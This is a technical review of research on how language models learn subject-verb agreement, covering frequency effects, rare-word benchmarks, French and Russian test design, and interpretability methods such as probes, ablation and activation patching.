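BERT's error rate was 5.5 points higher on unseen pairs in natural sentences and 2 points higher in nonce ones. A model that had only memorized pairs would have done no better than chance on unseen ones, so these results are good evidence that BERT had learned something more general. The nonce result is more convincing because natural sentences often contain other marks of number, such as *two* before the subject or another plural verb.

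But frequency had a large effect. In nonce sentences, BERT's error rate was 2.2 per cent when the correct verb form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5 per cent when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common. The plural verb *combat*, for instance, is spelled like a common noun, and Wikipedia contains it 102 times as often as *combats*.

To check that frequency was the cause, Wei and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs, put back a controlled number and trained new models. Errors became rarer as the number of examples of each form rose from 1 to 10,000. Adding examples of the competing form while keeping the number for the correct form constant increased errors.

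They explain the first effect by saying that BERT applies the right rule but hasn't learned whether a rare verb form is singular or plural. This doesn't explain why a common competing form lowers accuracy so much. The experiment can't show whether, in those cases, frequency overrides a rule BERT has learned or BERT has no general rule at all.

Russian verbs should show the same effects, perhaps more strongly. Wei and colleagues estimate that BERT needed between 10 and 100 examples of a verb to learn its number. A Russian verb has many forms, so some forms of a rare verb may appear less often than that. But the models in that study stored each verb form as a single token, which hid its ending. A model that splits a rare Russian verb into several tokens may be able to use the ending.

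### Verbs that a model seldom uses

Newman and colleagues, who put about a thousand verbs into Marvin and Linzen's templates, scored the results in two ways. One score counts all the verbs equally. The other gives more weight to verbs that the model itself considers likely. For a given beginning c, it is the probability of all the correct forms divided by the probability of all the correct and wrong forms:

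weighted score = Σ P(correct form | c) / Σ [P(correct form | c) + P(wrong form | c)]

If a model gives *are* and *exist* a total probability of 0.7 after *The keys to the cabinet*, and *is* and *exists* a total of 0.3, the score is 0.7. This score estimates how often the model would write the right form if it chose among these verbs. The table gives the results for the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019.

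| Construction | Original verbs | All verbs equally | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One noun | 100% | 86% | 90% |
| Inside a reported clause | 89% | 65% | 96% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 96% | 76% | 84% |
| Across an object relative clause | 99% | 89% | 95% |

Testing more verbs lowered the score in every row, so the original templates overstated the model's command of agreement. But the drop was smallest for object relative clauses and largest for reported clauses, where matching the verb to the nearest noun gives the right answer. If unusual verbs mainly made the model lose track of structure, we would expect the opposite. Part of the drop may come from the test itself, because after *The officer* the word *experience* could be a noun, as in *the officer experience*.

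The best evidence in the models' defence is in the last column. Newman and colleagues found scores up to 40 per cent higher on verbs to which a model assigned a high probability than on unlikely ones, so errors are concentrated on verbs that the model would seldom produce in that position.

In Russian, a test like CLAMS, which has few verbs, could mislead in the same way as the original templates, but RuBLiMP's much larger vocabulary reduces the risk.

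### Rare words in newer tests

*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 small English models, half trained on 10 million words and half on 100 million. The test words ranged from forms that occurred more than 512 times in the training text to forms that never occurred, such as a plural whose singular the model had seen. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the sentences and filtered out any in which it could not identify the error.

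Accuracy was lower on rare words, and the drop was much larger for word meaning than for agreement. From the most frequent words to the rarest, agreement accuracy fell by 12.6 points in the models trained on 10 million words and by 7.9 points in those trained on 100 million. Accuracy on word meaning fell by 31.9 and 29.1 points. In the models trained on 100 million words, the rank correlation between word frequency and agreement accuracy was 0.48 and not statistically significant.

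The way words split into tokens probably explains part of the difference. When Algayres and colleagues trained further models on whole words, pieces of words or single letters, the models that used letters did best on grammar, and their scores fell only slightly on rare words. A model can recognise the plural *-s* on a noun it has hardly ever seen, but this knowledge of English word forms doesn't show that it can find the right noun. The long-distance sentences are a fairly weak test of that, because they all use a clause beginning *that can be*, which often contains no competing noun, as in *The strategist that can be trusted, analyzes*.

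In the most recent study, White and Arase (2026) tested models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral families on *FreqBLiMP*, a version of the English benchmark BLiMP with common, rare and very rare words. The common words mostly occur between 3 and 300 times per million words of text, and the very rare ones less than about once in 6 million.

Very rare words made sentences much less probable but lowered overall accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. Gemma 4 31B had the largest drop, so a bigger or newer model is not necessarily less affected. On the sets that test word forms, most of which involve agreement, the median change was a gain of 0.4 points. Accuracy fell mainly where the correct answer depends on a property of the particular word, such as whether a verb can be passive or whether a noun refers to a man or a woman.

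The same difference could help explain why most models did worse on gender than on number in RuBLiMP, since a model often has to learn the gender of Russian nouns word by word. However, neither LongTail-Swap nor FreqBLiMP covers Russian.

### Simple rules that solve a French test

French past participle agreement is the clearest example of a test that looks hard but that simple rules can mostly solve. In *Les offres que le directeur a acceptées* 'The offers that the director accepted', the participle *acceptées* is feminine plural because it agrees with *offres* 'offers'. The two words are linked through the relative pronoun *que* 'that', and the nearest noun, *directeur* 'director', is masculine singular.

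*Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?* (Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé, 2021) collected 68,497 such sentences from French books and tested only number agreement. It compared an LSTM and a transformer with four rules that ignore structure. *Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations* (Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé, 2022) added a fifth rule and 27,582 sentences in which an object relative clause separates a subject from its verb. The table gives the accuracies from the second study.

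| Rule or model | Participle | Subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
| First noun | 69.5% | 83.7% |
| Most recent noun | 88.6% | 77.5% |
| Most recent word that shows number | 60.3% | 66.9% |
| Majority of the words that show number | 70.0% | 75.9% |
| Noun before *que* | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| LSTM | 82.1% | 94.3% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 98.9% |

On participles, two of the rules scored higher than the LSTM, and one also scored higher than the transformer. A score of 94.6 per cent is therefore not enough to show that a model uses syntactic structure. Nonce sentences don't solve the problem, because they leave the order and number of the words unchanged. In the 2021 study, replacing the content words lowered the transformer's score by less than 1 point.

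Li and colleagues then sorted the sentences by how many of the five rules give the right form.

| Rules that give the right form | Participle: sentences | Transformer | Subject and verb: sentences | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 32,149 | 99.3% | 14,708 | 99.6% |
| Two | 10,621 | 87.4% | 3,166 | 97.7% |
| One | 2,870 | 76.9% | 1,451 | 96.8% |
| None | 987 | 73.8% | 269 | 94.1% |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the argument that transformers rely on these rules. It covers cases where all five rules give the wrong form, so any vote among them would also be wrong. The transformer still got 94.1 per cent of verbs and 73.8 per cent of participles right. It may have done worse on participles because only 0.35 per cent of the training sentences contained this kind of agreement.

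Word order mattered most in these hard cases. In the 2021 study, shuffling the words before the participle reduced the transformer's accuracy from 74.1 to 32.6 per cent on sentences where none of the four rules worked. Where all four worked, accuracy fell only from 99.0 to 88.0 per cent. The LSTM got just 34.9 per cent right where no rule worked, even without shuffling, so it was apparently following something close to the rules.

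The hardest sets are unbalanced. In the second study, 99 per cent of the participles in the last row and 96 per cent of the verbs are plural, so a program that always chose the plural would do very well. The transformer generally did better on singular forms, so a preference for plurals can't explain its success. But another model could pass by preferring plurals, so a balanced set would be safer.

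### Better sentences for Russian

The French method would be easy to apply to Russian. One could run the same rules on RuBLiMP and report accuracy only where they fail. Writing new sentences would allow more control, as in this pair, which contains the same words in two orders:

*Po vecheram student, kogda sosedi chitali, pel.*
*Po vecheram, kogda sosedi chitali, student pel.*
'In the evenings, when the neighbours were reading, the student sang.'

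The controller *student* is masculine singular nominative, so the target is the masculine singular *pel* 'sang', and the wrong form is the plural *peli*. *Vecheram* 'evenings', *sosedi* 'neighbours' and *chitali* 'were reading' are all plural.

| Rule for the last verb | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| First noun | *peli* (wrong) | *peli* (wrong) |
| Majority of nouns | *peli* (wrong) | *peli* (wrong) |
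| Nearest noun | *peli* (wrong) | *pel* |
| Nearest word that shows number | *peli* (wrong) | *pel* |
| First nominative noun | *pel* | *peli* (wrong) |
| Subject of the verb | *pel* | *pel* |

Only the last rule gives the right answer both times. Students and neighbours can both sing, so typical noun-verb pairings help little, and *sosedi* is nominative, so a model can't rule it out by case. Scoring *chitali* as well would catch more false rules. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), a rule that always matches the verb to the first noun gets a perfect score on the main verbs, but only 33 per cent when every verb in the sentence must be right.

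To remove the effect of frequency, a test should also include the plural *studenty* and compare how much the controller changes the preference for each form:

[log P(*pel* | *student*) − log P(*peli* | *student*)] − [log P(*pel* | *studenty*) − log P(*peli* | *studenty*)]

Here P is the probability of the verb given all the preceding words, including one noun or the other. If *peli* is more frequent or splits into fewer tokens, this affects both brackets equally and cancels out. Suppose a model gives *pel* 0.010 and *peli* 0.020 after *student*, but 0.002 and 0.030 after *studenty*. It prefers the wrong verb after *student*, but changing the subject from plural to singular makes *pel* 7.5 times as likely relative to *peli*. A test should report both results, because the model responds to the controller but not strongly enough to overcome its preference for the plural.

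LongTail-Swap uses groups of four sentences for a similar reason. When Algayres and colleagues scored ordinary pairs instead, the expected link between word frequency and agreement accuracy disappeared.

The three sentences about the lamps could measure how much models depend on repeated marks. If accuracy on *pogasli* is high after *starye* or *mignuli* but much lower when *lampy* is the only plural word, the model was probably copying the nearer mark. The test should use many subjects and verbs, preferably in combinations that never occur in the training text. Hobbs and McCoy did this in English by testing each verb with nouns that had never appeared in a sentence with it. This method requires known training data, which rules out most of the strongest models.

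Invented nouns avoid that requirement. In Studdiford and Misra's experiment with pictures, the models also performed above chance on nouns learned from text with agreeing verbs and words like *this*. In Russian, a single agreeing adjective can show that a noun is feminine, which a picture can't do. One could teach a model a new noun only in phrases such as *novaja* 'new' (F.SG) plus the noun, with no past-tense verbs or relative pronouns, and then test whether it prefers *pogasla* to *pogas* and *kotoraja* to *kotoryj*. The model would have no stored combinations of the noun with these forms, so it could succeed only by carrying the gender over from one kind of agreement to another.

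## What inside a model carries agreement?

When a model chooses the plural *pogasli* after *Lampy v uglu zala* 'The lamps in the corner of the hall', anyone with a copy of the model can inspect the calculations behind that choice. A transformer processes a sentence in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each position in the list is a unit, which many papers call a "neuron". Researchers can record the activations to find out where the model represents the plural, and change them to find out whether the verb form depends on that representation.

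### Probes, ablation and swapping

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the sentence from the activations. Suppose a researcher records the activations at *zala* 'of the hall' in many sentences that begin with either *Lampy v uglu zala* or the singular *Lampa v uglu zala*. The last three words are the same in both, so any difference in the activations at *zala* must come from the number of the subject. A probe that uses two units might learn the formula

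score = 2 × (activation of unit A) − (activation of unit B)

and predict a plural subject whenever the score is above zero. Activations of 0.9 and 0.3 give a score of 1.5, so the prediction is plural. Activations of 0.1 and 0.6 give −0.4, so it is singular. If the probe is also right about subjects that were not in its training data, the model still has the subject's number available when it has to predict the verb.

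A probe may find information that the model does not use. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, give this as one reason for caution about probes. Another is that a powerful probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model has learned.

Ablation means switching units off, usually by setting their activations to zero. If accuracy on the sentences about lamps falls from 95 to 60 per cent without unit A, the model's choice of verb depends on unit A. Researchers also need to switch off random units for comparison, because damage anywhere can make a model worse at everything. If accuracy doesn't fall, the unit may still carry number, since other units may carry it too.

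Swapping copies an activation from one sentence into another. Mueller and colleagues use sentences like *The doctor near the cars observes it*. They run the model on this sentence and on the version with *doctors*, copy one unit's activation from the plural version into the singular one, and leave the other units as they were. They then measure how much the copied value favours the plural verb:

ratio = P(*observe*) / P(*observes*)

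effect = (ratio after the swap / ratio before the swap) − 1

Suppose the model gives *observe* a probability of 0.01 and *observes* 0.04, a ratio of 0.25. If the swap raises *observe* to 0.02 and leaves *observes* unchanged, the ratio doubles and the effect is 1. An effect of 0 means the unit made no difference. One advantage over ablation is that the swap gives the unit a value it takes in an ordinary sentence, whereas ablation sets it to zero, a value some units may never take.

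Ablation and swapping can support the claim that particular units affect the verb's form, at least in the sentences tested, while a probe alone can only show that the information is present.

### Number units in older networks

The clearest example of individual units that track number comes from an LSTM. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) examined the two-layer, 1,300-unit English network from Gulordava and colleagues' experiment. They switched off one unit at a time. Accuracy on sentences with an attractor consistently fell to around chance only when they switched off unit 776 or unit 988.

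| Sentence | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The boy greets the guy* | 100% | little change | little change |
| *The boys near the car greet the guy* | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| *The boy near the cars greets the guy* | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |

Unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. Neither matters much when the verb comes right after the subject, because other units carry number over short distances. Those units encode the number of the most recent noun, so in *The boy near the cars* they switch from singular to plural at *cars*.

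Lakretz and colleagues also found a unit that stays active from the subject to its verb, even across a relative clause. It has unusually strong connections to the two number units, and while it is active, these connections keep new nouns from changing the stored value. This is good evidence that the network did more than match the verb to the nearest noun. The number units almost always had the right value even when the network chose the wrong verb. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the units that track the most recent noun may have interfered.

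In 2022, Mueller and colleagues applied swapping to the masked model mBERT, the left-to-right model XGLM and several single-language models, using sentences in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. For each construction, they took the 30 units with the largest effects. In English, different constructions shared many of these units, and hardly any of them mattered for common word pairs such as *coaxial cable*. Languages shared far fewer units, with overlap above chance in XGLM but mostly not in mBERT. Every subject and verb had to be a single token, which would rule out much of Russian.

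### Units that respond to errors

Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested seven newer left-to-right models, with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, on the 67 constructions in BLiMP. They measured the size of each unit's activation at the last token of every sentence, then compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences using a t statistic, which is the difference between the two averages divided by its uncertainty. For each construction, they kept the 1 per cent of units with the highest t values, or 870 units in Gemma, which has 34 layers of 2,560 units.

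The selection is fairly stable. Repeating it on two halves of the pairs for a construction gave two sets that overlapped by 63 to 95 per cent, depending on the construction. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 1 per cent.

The study tested whether the models need these units by selecting them with 500 pairs, then setting them to zero while testing the other 500. Accuracy fell by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 points for random units. Gemma lost 20.91 points, Mistral 12.72 and DeepSeek only 0.76. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop is 3.9 points. The 7.61-point average covers all 67 constructions, most of which do not test agreement.

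The result depends on how many units are changed and how, as the average losses show:

| Share of units | Replacement value | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1% | the model's average activation | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

The small difference in the third row isn't surprising, since removing one unit in twenty does general damage to a model. The last row is more of a problem. In five of the models the average activation is almost zero, so the two kinds of replacement should have nearly the same effect. The extra damage from random units therefore probably comes from GPT-2 XL and Gemma. If Gemma is sensitive to changes in any of its units, its large loss in the main experiment is harder to interpret.

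Three types of English agreement shared units: subject and verb, determiner and noun (*these lamps*), and reflexive pronoun (such as *himself*) and antecedent. Each type shared 15 to 23 per cent of its units with the other two, but only 6 to 8 per cent with constructions that don't involve agreement. No unit was selected for all 67 constructions, so there is no sign of a general "grammar unit".

Some of the shared units may respond to any unexpected word. Kryvosheieva and colleagues made a control set by replacing a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that distinguished these sentences from the originals overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33 per cent, close to the lowest figure for agreement, 15 per cent.

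It is also unclear what the selected units do. The measurement is taken at the end of the sentence, usually after the error, so a unit can be selected because it responds to the error. The LSTM units, by contrast, held the subject's number until the verb. Ablation doesn't fully separate these two functions, because the accuracy score compares whole sentences. A unit that responds to a wrong verb can affect the score by lowering the probability of later words, even if it had no effect on the probability of the verb itself.

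Larger models also seem to have units that matter mainly for language. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, including subject-verb agreement. They used an approximation of swapping to find the 0.1 per cent of units that mattered most for each task, then replaced those units' activations while the model did the other tasks. Replacing the activations of units for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 points, but on reasoning tasks by less than 0.5 points. These figures combine agreement with other language skills.

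### Russian and English in the same model

For Russian, Kryvosheieva and colleagues used RuBLiMP and only one model, Gemma. The selected units were less stable than in English: those selected using each half of the pairs overlapped by 66 per cent on average, compared with 82.5 per cent. Sets for the same type of agreement again tended to share more units with each other than with other sets. This difference was clearest for noun phrases and relative pronouns, and there was little difference for some other types.

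Units for Russian agreement overlapped with units for English agreement by 9.99 per cent on average. The overlap between Chinese and English was 2.22 per cent, not far above the 1 per cent expected by chance. Both figures are well below the overlap between types of agreement within Russian or Chinese, so most of these units seem to be specific to one language.

The tests in the three languages cover different things, which complicates the comparison. RuBLiMP's anaphor agreement category tests *kotoryj* 'which', while the English category tests words like *himself*. The Chinese pairs include the choice of classifier, a word that goes between a numeral and its noun and depends on the noun's meaning. Chinese may share less with English because the agreement itself is less similar.

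A second comparison avoids this problem by using only subject-verb number agreement, with sentence pairs from MultiBLiMP in 90 languages. In Gemma, the overlap between two languages ranged from zero, as for Tamil and Breton, to 71.84 per cent for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Among the 57 languages with complete entries in a database of grammatical features, those with more similar syntax shared more units. But related languages like Serbo-Croatian and Czech also have similar words and endings, so syntax may not be the cause of the overlap.

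Kryvosheieva and colleagues report ablations only for English sentences, so the Russian evidence is correlational. Some of Gemma's units respond differently when a Russian sentence contains an error, but the study doesn't show that choosing the right form depends on them. One could test this by switching off the units found with Russian subjects and predicates, then measuring accuracy on *kotoryj*. Switching off the English agreement units and testing Russian would show whether the shared units matter in both languages.

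### Conjugating verbs in 29 languages

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, used swapping in 29 languages, including Russian. The study is from August 2026, but its six models date from 2022 to 2024. It looks at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one token to another. All the prompts follow the same pattern, which in Russian is

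*Sprjazhenie glagola rabotat' v nastojashchem vremeni: On rabotaet*
'Conjugation of the verb *work* in the present tense: He works'

The controller *on* 'he' and the target *rabotaet* 'works' are both third person singular. The researchers change the pronoun, for example to *ja* 'I', which requires *rabotaju*. They keep only verbs whose two forms differ in just the last token, such as *-et* and *-ju* if the model splits the words there. The model therefore receives the stem and has to predict the ending. They also drop prompts that the model gets wrong.

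They then run the model on the prompt with *ja*, but replace the output of one attention head with its output from the prompt with *on*. If the model's preference is log P(*-et*) − log P(*-ju*), the effect of the head is

recovery = (preference after the swap − preference with *ja*) / (preference with *on* − preference with *ja*)

For instance, if the preference is 4 with *on*, −3 with *ja* and −1.6 after the swap, the head has restored 1.4 of the 7 points, a recovery of 0.2. Repeating this for every head gives a map of which heads matter. Gidi and colleagues correlate the maps for two languages, ignoring whether each head's effect is positive or negative. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same heads matter, in the same proportions.

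Russian is one of 24 languages in the study whose verbs change with the subject in these prompts. The average correlation between such languages was 0.59. It was highest for the change from 'I' to singular 'you' (0.69) and lowest for the change from 'they' to 'we' (0.50). The study doesn't discuss Russian separately. It reports that the similarity is widespread and not limited to closely related languages, so Russian probably shares some of these heads. But the standard deviation was 0.32, so the correlation for any particular pair of languages may be far from the average.

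To include languages without verb agreement, the researchers used a second measure, based only on how much a swap raises the score of the right token. By this measure, the 24 languages resembled one another much more than they resembled Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish. English was in between. In all six models, the English map moved closer to those of the 24 languages when the prompt involved the third person singular, the only form in which an English verb takes an ending. This suggests that the shared heads are involved in choosing an ending and don't just respond to the common prompt.

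### Syntax or verb tables?

The answer to each of these prompts is an entry in a conjugation table, a common kind of text on the web. A model could have memorized such tables or learned that *-ju* goes with *ja*. It never has to find the subject, because the pronoun comes right before the verb and nothing else in the prompt could be the subject. The nearest-noun rule, extended to pronouns, would give the right answer every time.

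The results are still relevant to syntax. In *Ja rabotaju v Moskve* 'I work in Moscow', information also has to pass from the pronoun to the verb, and the same heads may well carry it. It is much less certain whether they are also involved in *Lampy v uglu zala pogasli*. Mueller and colleagues found that the layers with the largest effects depended on whether the subject and verb were adjacent. In the LSTM, the long-distance number units hardly mattered when the subject and verb were adjacent.

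The prompts also leave out the harder part of Russian agreement. They use only the present tense, where verbs don't mark gender. The requirement that two forms differ only in their last token probably excludes many verbs whose stem changes, such as *ljubit'* 'to love', which has *ljublju* 'I love' but *ljubit* 'he loves'. Agreement may also rely on other parts of the model. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched the parts of each layer separately, they found most of their English agreement units outside the attention heads, in the part that processes each token individually.

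Gidi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to ordinary sentences. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives more general grounds for doubt. It cites several studies in which the units found by swapping changed with the choice of sentence pairs, or in which a result from one fixed template did not always hold for paraphrases. A direct check would be to swap the outputs of the heads found with the Russian prompts between *Lampa v uglu zala* and *Lampy v uglu zala*. If the preferred verb changed from *pogasla* to *pogasli*, the heads would be doing more than looking up endings for pronouns.

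### Shared grammatical features

A model can also represent number as a pattern across many units, which the methods above may miss. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for such patterns with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns a large set of patterns, called features, and approximates a layer's activations by adding up a few of them:

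activations ≈ constant + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Each v is a feature, and each f is its strength, which is usually zero. A feature often has a clearer meaning than a single unit. For example, one feature in Llama-3-8B indicates plural nouns in several languages.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained probes for number, gender, tense and other categories in 23 languages, and listed the 32 features with the most influence on each probe. Languages shared up to half of the features for the same category. One feature was on the list for all 15 languages that mark gender. In Llama, removing every feature that at least two languages shared reduced the probes' accuracy to 61 per cent on average. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it almost as far, to 64 per cent.

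This ablation measures the effect on the probes, not on the model's choice of words. In a separate experiment, the researchers strengthened one feature while Llama translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed one of number, gender or tense in the translation without changing the other two. However, they usually had to raise the feature far above its normal strength, and the model sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that strongly affected a probe had no similar effect on what the model wrote. The experiment also doesn't show that the feature carries number from controller to target, because a translation can become plural throughout, with noun and verb still agreeing.

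### Do better probe scores go with better grammar?

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters and found no clear relationship between their probe scores and their results on grammatical tests. If models use the structure that a probe finds, one might expect those with better probe scores to do better on the tests.

They used three syntax probes. The best known is the structural probe, which is meant to recover a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. In *Lampy v uglu pogasli* 'The lamps in the corner went out', *lampy* is one link from the verb, and *uglu*, which depends on *lampy*, is two links from it. The probe learns to transform the activations so that the distances between words match these counts. Its score is the share of links it recovers.

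Agarwal and colleagues trained the probes on English newspaper text and applied them to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP. They then tested whether a model's probe score predicted its BLiMP accuracy. After a correction for the number of predictors, none of the three probes explained more than 5 per cent of the variation between models, and no result was statistically significant. For subject-verb agreement, the relationship was slightly negative.

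Two of the probes did predict accuracy on reflexive pronouns. But a control probe, which recovered only the similarity of words out of context, predicted accuracy on irregular forms, although the two should be unrelated. With so many comparisons, a few such matches will occur by chance.

The researchers also looked at individual sentences in four difficult sets, two of which test subject-verb agreement. They checked whether the structural probe found the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. In three of the four sets, the two results matched in only 40 to 60 per cent of cases for most models, about as often as if they were unrelated.

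How much this counts against probing is debatable. A study of only 32 models could easily miss a moderate relationship. For the structural probe, the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.28, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 0.6. The study also combines left-to-right models with masked ones, which need a different score with known flaws, and this adds variation unrelated to syntax.

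Another reply is that these probes measure the wrong thing. A model needs only the subject's number to choose a verb, and it could store that without representing the structure of the whole sentence, as the LSTM did with its two units. A probe for the subject's number might predict accuracy better. But anyone who accepts this reply can no longer treat a good score on sentence structure as evidence of how a model handles agreement.

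A model can also represent the structure correctly and still produce the wrong form. In mBERT, Mueller and colleagues found many units that strongly favoured the correct verb, but the model as a whole favoured it only weakly, because a larger number of units with small opposite effects nearly cancelled them out. If models differ mainly in how much of this interference they have, probe scores won't predict their accuracy, even if all of them use the structure.

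Agarwal and colleagues did not change any activations, so their result doesn't conflict with the ablation studies. They argue that a failure in English suggests the same would hold for other languages, which seems likely but not certain. Russian case endings show a noun's role more explicitly than English does, which could make the task easier for both the probe and the model.

### When the subject and verb connect

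The layer at which a structure appears may matter as well as how accurate it is. *Derivational Probing* (2025) applies a structural probe to each layer of two versions of BERT. It then calculates an average layer for each part of the sentence's structure, giving more weight to layers where the probe's score rises more. For example, if the score for a link rises equally at layers 4 and 6 only, the average is layer 5. In both versions, links inside small phrases such as *the senators* appeared before links between the verb and its subject or object. In GPT-2, both kinds of link appeared at about the same layers.

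The study then compared correct and incorrect answers on 1,000 English pairs, based on sentences such as *The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes*. When a model chose the wrong verb, the main links tended to appear too early in BERT-base, the smaller version, and too late in BERT-large. *Derivational Probing* interprets this as a sign that there is a best time to connect the subject with its verb.

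The evidence for this is thin. BERT-base got 16 pairs wrong and BERT-large 17, and the effects go in opposite directions. The error bars show how much the results vary when the probe is retrained, not how much they would vary with other sentences. In both failures the paper illustrates, such as *The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes*, the two nouns before the verb are plural. The models can't have confused the subject with an attractor there, so a preference for the form *avoids* or an effect of the scoring is at least as likely.

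Russian could provide many more failures to study. RuBERT-base, a model of similar design, got about 116 of the 1,000 pairs wrong in RuBLiMP's gender set with attractors. Swapping activations layer by layer in those sentences would show whether the timing of the link causes the errors or only accompanies them.
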